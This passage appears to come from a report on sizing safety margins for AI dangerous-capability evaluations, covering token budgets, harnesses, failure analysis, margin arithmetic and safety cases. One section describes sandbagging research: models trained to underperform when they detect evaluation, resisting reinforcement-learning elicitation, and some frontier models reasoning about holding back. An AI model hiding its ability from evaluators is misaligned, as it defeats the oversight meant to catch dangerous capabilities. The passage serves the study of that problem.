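The small gains on software tasks also depend on the starting token budget, which is usually already large for those two benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the same programme of work, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million. So a developer has to estimate the remaining gain from the budget at which its own test stopped, and a published figure that starts from a different budget is little help.

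The study counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. This is realistic for hacking, where an attacker finds out at once whether an exploit works, but less so for making a pathogen, where a check may take weeks of laboratory work. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether it was right and 9.3 when it did not. AISI suspects that extra computing helps less where feedback is missing, late or noisy. A margin for hacking may therefore need to allow more for larger computing budgets than a margin for biology.

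McFadyen and colleagues also measured whether the models were still improving when the budget ran out. If $y$ is the score and $B$ the largest budget tested, the rate of improvement at the end is

$$g = \frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

in points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million. Then $g$ is about 10, and if the trend continued, a budget of 100 million tokens would bring the score to about 73%. Nothing guarantees that it would continue, but a steep curve does warn the evaluator that the test stopped too early. On AISI's set of short hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still gaining more than 1 point per tenfold increase at the limit of 50 million tokens.

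AISI converted some of these gains into time horizons, which are easier to compare with a margin. A model's time horizon here is the length of hacking task it completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a factor of six.

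These numbers are large compared with the margins discussed so far. The hypothetical developer in the opening section had a factor of two left for better elicitation. If it had tested at 2.5 million tokens, the gain from a larger budget alone could have exceeded that margin several times over.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. When AISI reported its earlier trend at 2.5 million tokens, it said the longest task in the set was 12 hours long, and the newest models were already completing the longest tasks nearly every time. The 14-hour estimate probably extends the fitted curve beyond the longest task, so the true factor could be quite different from seven.

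A small token budget limits performance most on long tasks, because they need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need, across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens required rose roughly in proportion to the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If that relation holds, a budget 20 times as large is enough for tasks between 20 and about 70 times as long, although the model may fail them for other reasons. AISI found a lot of variation around the trend and has not yet published the full analysis.

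One of its tests, a simulated attack on a network called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving on such simulations at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. A later version of the model, which McFadyen and colleagues analysed, levelled off on The Last Ones within 100 million tokens, but only after reaching a high share of the attack's 32 steps. AISI notes that on MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

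Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones, mostly because they solve harder tasks and do so more consistently. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that applied the gain measured on last year's model to this year's would probably set the allowance too low.

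Only part of this gap belongs in the margin. If the evaluator could have afforded 50 million tokens but stopped at 2.5 million, the difference is missed elicitation, which running the longer test removes. The margin has to cover token budgets that the people the developer worries about can't afford today but will be able to afford next year, since the price of a token keeps falling. It also has to cover everything that McFadyen and colleagues left out. They did no fine-tuning and built no benchmark-specific scaffolds, and they describe their results as a lower bound.

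### Two scaffolds on the same model

Some scaffold changes both raise the score and cut the cost. The clearest recent cases come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, calls its scaffolds "harnesses".

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly on these games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the history grew too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletions with compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text.

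OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's organisers found a similar effect in September with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize published both results on the same day.

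The two headline figures also come from different reasoning effort settings. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at a lower setting called "high". When both harnesses used the same setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum effort, and 54.8% and 99.9% at high effort. The 99.9% result cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the runs at maximum effort. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

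So an evaluator who had used only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what Astra could do on these games, even if they had spent more on reasoning. ARC Prize had a good reason to use that harness, because it puts models from different companies on equal terms. But a dangerous capability test is meant to find out how much a model can do, so the evaluator should use whatever setting gets the best performance from it.

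The two scores don't measure how fast elicitation improves. Both harnesses existed on the day of the test, and OpenAI had written about the relevant settings five weeks earlier, so most of the gap comes from elicitation that was already available but missed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many outlets, TNW included, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. That comparison mixed a change of model with a change of scaffold.

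A developer also can't turn the gap into a factor for its margin. A score of 99.9% is at the top of the scale, so nobody can tell how much harder the games could have been before Astra failed, and puzzle games with fixed rules are very different from hacking or biology. The result matters for margins mainly because an outsider with access to an existing product could have made this much difference by switching on two settings.

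Published evaluations are generally a poor source of such comparisons because most leave out the settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that tested language models and found that only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. It also gives an illustration in which the effects of weak settings multiply until a test captures just 12% of a model's best performance. The 12% isn't an estimate of the elicitation gap because, as the paper acknowledges, several steps in the illustration change the model as well as the setting.

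### Estimating gains from failed runs

A developer can estimate how much later elicitation could add for its own model by reading the model's failed runs. METR designed the categories described earlier (spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs) for this purpose.

Suppose 80 of a test's 200 runs succeed, for a raw score of 40%. The evaluator judges that 30 of the 120 failures are spurious, 20 are tradeoffs and 70 are real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 55%, and counting the tradeoffs too raises it to 65%. On the rough conversion used above, with tasks of equal length and a slope of 1, those scores correspond to horizons 1.8 and 2.8 times the measured one. Near-term elicitation might therefore lengthen the horizon by a factor of two or three.

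The estimate depends on correctly sorting spurious failures from real ones, and METR suggested some signs to look for. An attentive person could usually spot and correct a spurious failure without knowing the subject, and spurious failures tend to recur in the same direction. If a model always gives up early because it assumes the task is simpler than it is, a little fine-tuning will probably fix this. If it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how long a task will take, it is more likely to lack the necessary judgement, which METR would count as a real failure.

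Counting a run that failed on one bug as a success can overstate the gain, because the run might have hit a second problem a few steps later. METR's guidelines let the evaluator repair the fault and continue the run from that point, which takes longer but avoids guessing whether it would have succeeded. But an evaluator who doesn't recognise the fix will record a spurious failure as a real one, which understates the gain.

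ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of that second error. When OpenAI's staff looked through GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, they at first saw it dwell on each move and make little progress, which looks like a lack of ability. ARC Prize had seen much the same with an earlier model. The staff didn't find the cause, which two settings could remove, until they examined what the harness was deleting.

The categories also go out of date. METR's 2024 examples of real failures included models' difficulty, on long tasks, compressing everything they need into their context window. Compaction now deals with much of that difficulty, and McFadyen and colleagues took it from a standard software package. An evaluator following the 2024 list would have left those runs as failures and missed the later gain. The method is therefore useful for the next few months, when most of the gains will come from fixes that people already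 know about. Over a longer period, the developer also has to assume that some of the real failures will be fixed, and sorting failures doesn't show how many.

### Models that hide ability

All of these estimates assume that the model is trying to do well. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, creates a different kind of error. Better tools and larger budgets may not correct it, because the model can waste them.

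Researchers study this by building models that hide an ability, so they know what elicitation should recover. In early experiments, they trained a model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Exploration Hacking* and report that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, largely recovered the hidden ability. A later comparison of several methods on such models found that fine-tuning was generally the most effective.

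Jang and colleagues made elicitation harder by training a 14-billion-parameter model to avoid making good attempts at particular kinds of task while working normally on others. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries, so it has nothing to reinforce if the model never makes a good attempt. On a set of coding problems, the original model passed about 65% of the test cases, while the retrained model passed about 20% whenever it saw a sign that it was being evaluated.

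Reinforcement learning failed to recover the ability of the strongly locked models, although it doubled or tripled the scores of models with a weaker lock. In a biology test, the locked model's accuracy fell even though the training rewarded accuracy. The flat results on the coding problems would have looked to an evaluator like those of a model that had reached its limit.

Other methods did better. When Jang and colleagues trained the locked coding models directly on examples of good work, even the strongly locked one recovered within about 100 training steps. A second model that read the outputs could distinguish the locked models from merely weak ones. Adding a little random noise to the weights also revealed the lock, because performance on the suppressed tasks briefly improved instead of getting worse, as would be expected.

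This is only partly reassuring. The researchers had trained the lock into the model themselves, and the model reasoned openly about underperforming, which makes it easier to catch. Good examples may also be hard to get for dangerous tasks. Jang and colleagues suggest using examples from weaker trusted models or from easier tasks, but they left that for later work. They also tested frontier models without such a lock. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, but the models were much less inclined to act on such a plan.

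A wider elicitation margin is a poor defence against hidden ability. A developer can extrapolate from past gains due to better scaffolds and larger budgets, but a model could hide almost any amount of ability, and gains from earlier models that weren't hiding any don't help estimate how much. The developer needs a separate check, and METR's 2024 guidelines proposed running the whole elicitation procedure on a deliberately locked model. If the procedure can't recover an ability that the evaluators know is there, a low score on a real model is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

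## Turning the estimate into a margin

To turn a range of estimated later gains into an alert level, which has to be a single number, a developer must decide how far ahead to look and what chance it will accept that the margin is too small. It must also consider whether the weights could leave its control. METR's 2024 protocol gives a procedure but leaves these choices to the developer.

### Measure, adjust, compare

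The evaluator tests the model, adjusts its score and compares the result with a threshold. METR ties each threshold to a decision, such as using the model inside the company or releasing it.

METR expresses the score in hours. It sorts the tasks into seven levels, from tasks of one to four minutes upwards, with each level four times as long as the one below. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages to get a total $L$. The horizon in hours is then

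$$H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}.$$

In one of METR's examples, a model completes every task at the lowest level, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four, and none at the top two. The rates add up to 3.34, giving a horizon of about 1.7 hours. METR wanted a continuous, evenly spaced score partly so that a developer could describe a safety buffer in the same terms. Each half-level increase in the score doubles the horizon, so a margin stated in doublings is easy to apply. METR had not yet tested experimentally whether the score rises smoothly with elicitation effort.

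To turn the score into a decision, the developer needs a risk tolerance, which is the probability of catastrophe it will accept, and a threat model, which estimates how likely an agent with a given score is to cause a catastrophe. It also needs to adjust the measured score for what the model could do after more scaling or "n months of elicitation effort". METR did not give a value for $n$.

The right adjustment depends on the decision. A developer about to publish a model's weights has to allow for fine-tuning by anyone who downloads them. A developer planning a fourfold increase in effective compute has to be sure it can safely hold the resulting model's weights. The same model may therefore be below the alert level for internal use and above it for open release.

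In November 2025 METR used a version of this procedure to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR drew many plausible combinations of starting horizon and growth rate from past data and projected each six months ahead. It started the projections 60 days in the past, in case OpenAI had been using a similar model internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Other ways of extrapolating mostly gave answers below 20 hours, so METR used 20 hours as its upper bound. It judged that agents at that level were still unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people.

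The bound of 20 hours was about 7.4 times the measured horizon. A developer can't use that factor as an elicitation margin, because it covered new models as well as better use of existing ones. METR's projection was also conditional on the trend holding, so it did not cover a sudden algorithmic breakthrough.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented. A developer sets its capability threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours and wants to know at what measured horizon it should act. It measures gains in doublings, so a factor of 8 is three doublings, and gains that multiply the horizon can be added.

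The developer is uncertain about two quantities:

- The present elicitation gap has a median of 0.3 doublings and a standard deviation of 0.6.
- Gains from new elicitation methods over the next six months have a median of 0.7 doublings and a standard deviation of 0.8.

A median gap of 0.3 applies only if testing was thorough. An evaluator that stopped at a small token budget might need a much larger figure, since AISI found a sevenfold gain, or 2.8 doublings, from a larger budget alone.

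If both quantities follow a normal distribution and are independent, their medians add and so do their variances. The total has a median of $0.3+0.7=1.0$ doublings and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2}=1.0.$$

A margin of one doubling would put the alert level at 20 hours, and elicitation would carry a model at that level past the threshold half the time. In a normal distribution, 95% of cases lie below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the median. To cover 95% of cases, the developer therefore needs $1.0+1.645\approx 2.65$ doublings, a factor of about 6.3. The alert level is

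$$\frac{40}{2^{2.645}}\approx 6.4 \text{ hours}.$$

Covering 99% of cases takes 3.33 doublings, which is a factor of 10 and an alert level of 4 hours.

Adjusting the score instead gives the same results. With the 95% margin, a model measured at 5 hours has an adjusted horizon of 31 hours and passes, while one measured at 8 hours has an adjusted horizon of 50 hours and sets off the alert. The same distribution also gives the chance that later gains will carry a model with a given score past the threshold. For example, a model measured at 10 hours is two doublings below the threshold, and the total gain exceeds two doublings in 16% of cases.

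The factor of 6.3 is close to Anthropic's old 6x buffer, which was in effective compute, only by coincidence.

The normal distribution gives a 31% chance that the present gap is below zero, which can't happen if the model's successes are genuine. This has little effect, because counting negative gains as zero lowers the coverage by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The assumption of independence matters more, because a model that makes good use of long runs may gain both from methods the evaluator missed and from methods people invent later. If the correlation between the two gains is 0.5, the 95% margin becomes a factor of 8 and the alert level falls to 5 hours.

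### How far ahead to look

The margin has to cover the time between tests plus the time it takes to run the tests and put new safeguards in place. Testing takes weeks and new safeguards may take longer, so few developers that test every six months could rely on a six-month allowance. If testing and safeguards together take three months, the margin has to cover nine months, which requires a factor of 9.4 and an alert level of 4.2 hours.

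Suppose instead that the developer wants to cover twelve months, and that the gains in the two half-years are independent. The median total is now 1.7 doublings and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2+0.8^2}\approx 1.28.$$

The 95% margin is 3.81 doublings, a factor of 14, and the alert level is 2.9 hours. In doublings, the margin is less than twice the six-month one, partly because the present gap counts only once and partly because a slow half-year may follow a fast one. If fast progress tends to persist, fast and slow half-years offset each other less. If the half-years are perfectly correlated, the factor is about 23 and the alert level is 1.8 hours.

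Shorter intervals reduce the margin needed. A developer that could test and respond within three months would need only a factor of 4, so its alert level would be 10 hours. It could get almost the same result by keeping the six-month period and testing thoroughly enough to close the present gap, although this would also raise the model's measured score.

These periods only make sense while the developer controls the weights. METR (2024) intended its margin to cover improvements by the developer before the next evaluation and by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights. METR's elicitation guidelines also include improvements by employees who can modify the model. Once someone else holds the weights, a worse result at the next test comes too late, so the margin must cover improvements for as long as anyone has a use for the model.

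Over three years, at the same rate of independent gains, the example requires a factor of about 230 and an alert level of 10 minutes. That probably overstates the need, because an old model is unlikely to keep improving at the same pace for that long. But the existing measurements don't show when the gains run out, so a developer planning an open release has little basis for choosing a much smaller factor.

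A developer could argue that the period ends once better models are freely available, since an attacker would then use one of those. This argument works for a single model that adds almost nothing to what attackers have, but it is a poor rule for a whole industry. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn against judging open releases this way. If each developer compares its model with what is already available, every release makes the next one look acceptable, and the total risk keeps growing.

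### Stacked buffers

A developer might work out a 95% margin for each uncertainty and add the margins, instead of combining the uncertainties first. In the example, the present gap would need a margin of 1.29 doublings and the six-month gains would need 2.02. The total of 3.30 doublings, a factor of 9.9, would lower the alert level to about 4 hours.

Stacking overshoots because both quantities rarely turn out badly at once. The stacked margin covers about 98.9% of cases, though everyone may believe it covers 95%. Stacking gives the right answer only if the two quantities are perfectly correlated.

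The overshoot grows with the number of buffers. With four independent sources of equal uncertainty, stacking doubles the allowance for uncertainty. Measurement noise is often one of these sources and can be large. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, about 1.1 doublings on either side of the estimate, which implies a standard deviation of 0.57 doublings. If the developer in the example combines noise of that size with its other two uncertainties, the factor rises from 6.3 to 7.4 and the alert level falls to 5.4 hours.

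Raman and colleagues let developers compare either the mean estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold. Using the upper end is reasonable by itself. But if the developer also applies the factor of 6.3, the effective factor is 13.5, and a model sets off the alert at about 3 hours.

Stacking can easily happen by accident when different teams handle different parts of the calculation. One team picks a cautious threshold, another picks a cautious elicitation gap, and then management adds an extra margin to be safe. The developer can avoid this by having each team report a median and a spread, then adding a single safety margin at the end.

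### How much to cover

The choice of 95% has been arbitrary so far, but a simple rule connects it to the losses from setting the margin too wide or too narrow. Let $a$ be the loss from each doubling of margin that turns out to be unnecessary, including delay, security expenses and reduced use of the model. Let $b$ be the loss from each doubling by which the margin falls short, and let $F(m)$ be the probability that a margin of $m$ doublings is wide enough.

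Widening the margin slightly wastes money at rate $a$ if it was already wide enough, which has probability $F(m)$. Otherwise it prevents harm at rate $b$. The best margin is where the two balance:

$$a\,F(m)=b\,\bigl(1-F(m)\bigr), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(m)=\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

A developer that covers 95% of cases therefore treats a doubling of shortfall as 19 times as bad as a doubling of unused margin. At 99%, the ratio is 99. If the two were equally bad, the developer would cover only half of all cases and set its alert level at 20 hours.

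The developer doesn't need to know the ratio precisely. Raising it about fivefold, from 19 to 99, lowers the alert level only from 6.4 hours to 4. But the developer does need to consider what response the alert triggers, because that determines $a$. METR recommended very conservative thresholds for a first evaluation, partly because the right response to crossing one would often be to pause and build better tests, which costs less than taking measures against a risk that might not exist. If the first response costs a fifth as much as full safeguards, the rule puts coverage at about 99%. The developer could then set two alert levels, with closer testing at 4 hours and full safeguards at 6.4.

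The cost $b$ is harder to settle because most of the harm from a shortfall would fall on people outside the company, while the company bears much of the loss from delay. A developer that counts only its own losses will choose too narrow a margin, which is a good reason for someone else to help set the ratio. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable. For now, they recommend that companies define acceptable levels of risk and use them to help set capability thresholds. They recommend that companies base decisions mainly on those thresholds because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for that role.

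They also point out that a limit on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Companies have the same incentive when they forecast elicitation gains. If the developer in the example lowers its median forecast for six months from 0.7 doublings to 0.4, the alert level rises from 6.4 hours to 7.9. The change would be hard to challenge, because the evidence is too weak to show which forecast is better.

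A developer can also start from an acceptable probability of catastrophe. METR gave the example of a company that keeps its risk below 1% over its lifetime, which might mean staying below 0.1% for each of the next few increases in scale. METR noted that most industries tolerate far less risk. Koessler and colleagues report that the US aviation standard for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour.

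A shortfall in the margin doesn't always lead to a catastrophe, so the chance of a shortfall can be higher than the 0.1% limit on the chance of a catastrophe. If 2% of shortfalls lead to a catastrophe, the developer can accept a 5% chance of a shortfall. If 20% do, the developer can accept only a 0.5% chance, which requires a factor of 12 and an alert level of 3.4 hours.

The chance of a shortfall also grows with the number of models. If a developer has ten models, each with an independent 5% chance of a shortfall, there is a 40% chance that at least one margin is too small. The chances probably aren't independent, since a better scaffold is likely to improve many models at once. That makes at least one shortfall less likely, but several margins may fail in the same month.

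### Thick tails, sudden gains and uneven harm

The coverage rule works for any distribution of gains if both costs are proportional to the size of the error. The margin it gives can still change a lot with the assumptions. The table varies the example in three ways.

| Assumption | Factor | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, 95% coverage | 6.3 | 6.4 hours |
| Normal distribution, 99% coverage | 10 | 4 hours |
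| Thick tails, 95% coverage | 8.4 | 4.7 hours |
| Thick tails, 99% coverage | 32 | 75 minutes |
| 4% chance of a sudden 16-fold gain, 95% coverage | 9.5 | 4.2 hours |
| 10% chance of a sudden 16-fold gain, 95% coverage | 32 | 75 minutes |
| Cost rate doubles with each doubling of shortfall | 6.9 | 5.8 hours |
| Cost rate rises tenfold with each doubling of shortfall | 9.0 | 4.4 hours |

The rows with thick tails use a distribution in which extreme gains are more common (Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom), scaled so that the middle half of cases covers the same range as before. A developer with a handful of past measurements could hardly tell it from the normal distribution, because nearly all of its data would come from the middle. Switching to the thick-tailed distribution changes the factor modestly at 95% coverage but more than triples it at 99%. A developer that wants very high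 coverage therefore relies on the part of the distribution it knows least about. Under the normal distribution, a factor of only 128 would reduce the chance of a shortfall to one in a billion, but no existing data could justify that figure.

Sudden gains cause a different problem. The scaffold in the payment-records example turned a complete failure into a success in one step, and a discovery like that could apply to many tasks. Suppose a single discovery might add four doublings to the usual gains. If the chance of this is 4%, a 95% margin can leave out most of the jump. If it is 10%, the margin has to cover nearly the whole jump, and the alert level drops to 75 minutes. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unknown discovery accurately enough to tell 4% from 10%. Theft of the weights has a similar effect, because it adds a small chance that the margin will have to cover a much longer period.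 A developer that keeps control of its model can watch for such events and respond to them, which will usually be less burdensome than setting a margin wide enough to absorb them.

The last two rows assume that each further doubling of the shortfall does more harm than the one before, because a model at four times the capability threshold may be able to do far more damage than one at twice the threshold. The harm starts at $19a$ per doubling and rises as the shortfall grows. Even a tenfold rise has a fairly small effect, because large shortfalls are rare in a normal distribution.

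If the tails are thick as well, the harm from large shortfalls grows faster than their probability falls. Expected harm is then infinite for every margin, so the calculation can't identify a best one. Real harm has some upper limit, but if the developer includes one in the calculation, the best margin depends almost entirely on where they set it. The developer would do better to use the margin for ordinary gains and rely on security and access controls for extreme ones.

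### Margins of fixed size

Because these calculations depend so heavily on uncertain inputs, some researchers have proposed margins of a fixed size. One proposal applies to laws that single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required reports above $10^{26}$. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) suggests that regulators could add a safety buffer "of an order of magnitude or so" to allow for future post-training enhancements. A regulator that believed the danger began at $10^{26}$ operations would then set the threshold at $10^{25}$.

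Citing Davidson and colleagues among others, they estimate that the gains from known enhancements are equivalent to multiplying training compute by up to 5 to 20, so a factor of ten is a plausible middle value. They also expect enhancements to improve gradually, and not to lift a model past others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Since some enhancements work better on larger models, the larger models should keep their lead.

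A rough conversion from effective compute to time horizon suggests that a tenfold margin in compute is narrower than it sounds. Anthropic's estimates, quoted earlier, put the growth of effective compute at about 35-fold a year, and METR found that time horizons had doubled every four to seven months. If the growth in compute fully explains the growth in horizons, ten times the compute is worth between 1.1 and 1.9 doublings, which makes the horizon roughly two to four times longer. In the worked example, a margin of that size would cover between 54% and 83% of cases.

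The coverage rule supports a wider buffer here, because Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to serve only as a first filter that leads to notification and closer testing, which cost relatively little. However, a wider buffer means a lower threshold, which covers more models. In July 2024, they counted a handful of models above $10^{25}$ operations and probably none above $10^{26}$. They warn that a threshold set well below the most advanced models would burden companies whose models turn out to be harmless.

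Raman and colleagues propose using a fixed fraction as the margin. They advise setting the threshold well below the level of human experts, for example halfway to it, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to release.

The size of this margin depends on the unit. If expert level corresponds to a horizon of 40 hours, halfway is 20 hours, which leaves a margin of one doubling. That covers half of the cases over six months. If experts score 80% on a test, halfway is 40%. On the rough conversion used earlier, with tasks of equal length and a slope of 1, going from 40% to 80% corresponds to a sixfold increase in horizon. Even a sixfold margin would be too small for an open release if gains continued for several years.

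Raman and colleagues defend thresholds that are "good, not perfect" when data are scarce, and a fixed margin has the practical advantage that a company can't shrink it by making a more optimistic forecast. But it also doesn't grow when elicitation improves faster, so someone has to check periodically that it is still large enough.

The most cautious fixed level came from METR's 2024 protocol, which offered a "very conservative" bound for models with a measured horizon below 1 hour. METR thought it unlikely that any of the protocol's decisions about such models, including a further fourfold increase in scale, would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. With the example's threshold of 40 hours, this would be a 40-fold margin. Such a wide margin makes sense if the developer also doesn't know where the danger begins, and METR thought uncertainty about the threshold was probably larger than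 uncertainty about a model's score.

Models have since passed the bound. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The comparison is approximate because METR calculated these horizons by fitting a curve instead of adding up levels, but both are well above 1 hour. METR had claimed only that models below the bound were very probably safe, so passing it doesn't show that a model is dangerous. By November 2025, METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too low for the two threats it was studying. But a developer whose model measures more than an hour can no longer rely on the bound, and has to estimate where the danger begins and how much elicitation could still add, and defend both estimates.

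## Justifying the margin in writing

In nuclear power, aviation and the railways, engineers defend estimates like these in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. An AI developer that relies on a margin argues from inability, claiming that its model can't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets a demanding standard for this argument, requiring the model to be too weak to be dangerous even if the developer published the weights, and to stay that way while people modify it in use.

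With a margin, the argument has four premises:

1. A model below the capability threshold cannot cause the harm in question.
2. The test score tracks the ability that the threshold describes.
3. On the day of the test, better elicitation could have raised the score by a factor of at most $g_1$.
4. New methods will raise it by a further factor of at most $g_2$ before the next review.

A model with a measured score of $s$ then stays below the threshold $T$ until the review, provided that

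$$s\,g_1\,g_2 < T.$$

The margin covers only the two factors, so it does little for a developer that has put the threshold in the wrong place or is testing the wrong skill. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests attaching a probability to each claim in a safety case. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of its threshold, 90% sure of its test, and has a margin that covers 95% of cases. If these are independent, the whole argument has about a 77% chance of holding. Widening the margin to cover 99% of cases raises this to 80%, while becoming 95% sure of the test raises it to 81%. In the earlier worked example, the wider margin would have lowered the alert level from 6.4 hours to 4, so better evidence about the test may well be the less burdensome improvement.

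### The threshold and the test

A developer supports its threshold with a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, how, and to what. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a technically trained person with no hacking expertise who attacks critical infrastructure. An AI model is too capable if it lets this person find or exploit flaws as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. They advise developers to start with the easiest attacks, since an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

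The developer may have missed a route to the harm, and even a very wide margin won't protect against that route. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes. In the newsletter article *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. He also expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

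Developers can ask outside specialists, including government agencies that know of unpublished attack methods, to review the threat model. Such a review makes it less likely that the threat model omits an attack route, but can't show that it covers all of them. A developer that rewrites a threshold could also publish how its existing models fare under the old and new wordings, so that readers can tell whether the change raised or lowered the threshold.

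The test needs its own justification because it measures a proxy for the harm. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. A developer would ideally decide which score matters by having both novices and apprentices attempt the challenges without AI. But people in a study don't have the motives of real attackers, and evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model fails. External validation of the tasks helps more with biased task selection than with the difference in motives.

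One recent biology test asks a model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus while getting past the screening that gene synthesis companies use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, when even the "low concern" level requires all ten. But Anthropic intends to retire the test and warns that the automatic scoring may reject workable designs and pass ones that would not function. The apparently wide margin is therefore weak evidence that the model is far from designing a working virus.

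### The elicitation and the forecast

A test result is a lower bound on a model's ability, but a safety case needs an upper bound. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives two ways to justify one. The evaluator can show that elicitation came close to the ceiling of what the model can do, or can extrapolate from the score to that ceiling, for instance from the past record of improvements in elicitation. The factors $g_1$ and $g_2$ are an extrapolation of this kind. Balesni and colleagues consider the upper bound hard to justify because the best techniques keep changing and no fixed set of rules can guarantee good elicitation.

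To support a small $g_1$, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning on practice tasks until they see no more spurious failures and further gains become small. An independent reviewer should then be able to read the transcripts. The effort required depends on the attacker, so a threat model about novices needs less elicitation than one about a state.

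An attacker may have something that even thorough evaluators lack. For example, a state might fine-tune a model on a private database of software vulnerabilities. An attacker may also build a better system around the model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) look for nine flaws planted in a program. It found all nine when it worked in a pipeline with pattern detection, a hand-made collection of exploits and a tool that checks for crashes. Without those components, it produced no confirmed crashes and cited the right line of code for only two flaws.

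Riegler and colleagues conclude that most of the ability came from the pipeline, which complicates the argument developers have to make. The model may contribute little to a high score achieved with an elaborate scaffold. A developer can separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's by running a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If the weaker model does about as well, withholding the stronger one would not prevent much harm.

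In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind call it naive to infer that outsiders can't cause harm because the developer's testers couldn't, since a bad actor may try much harder. When they test safeguards, they compensate by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. An evaluator measuring a model's capabilities could similarly use a larger token budget and better training examples than the expected attacker would have.

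Fine-tuning can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves hard physics problems best by running simulations. If the evaluator fine-tunes it on examples that derive exact solutions, the model may stop using simulations and score lower. The evaluator should therefore report the best score from any method, including tests without fine-tuning. The developer needs a separate argument that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.

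Developers should admit when elicitation falls short. In February 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model was "under-elicited" enough to undermine Anthropic's confidence in the result. A safety case that relied on that test would have needed a much larger $g_1$, or a different test.

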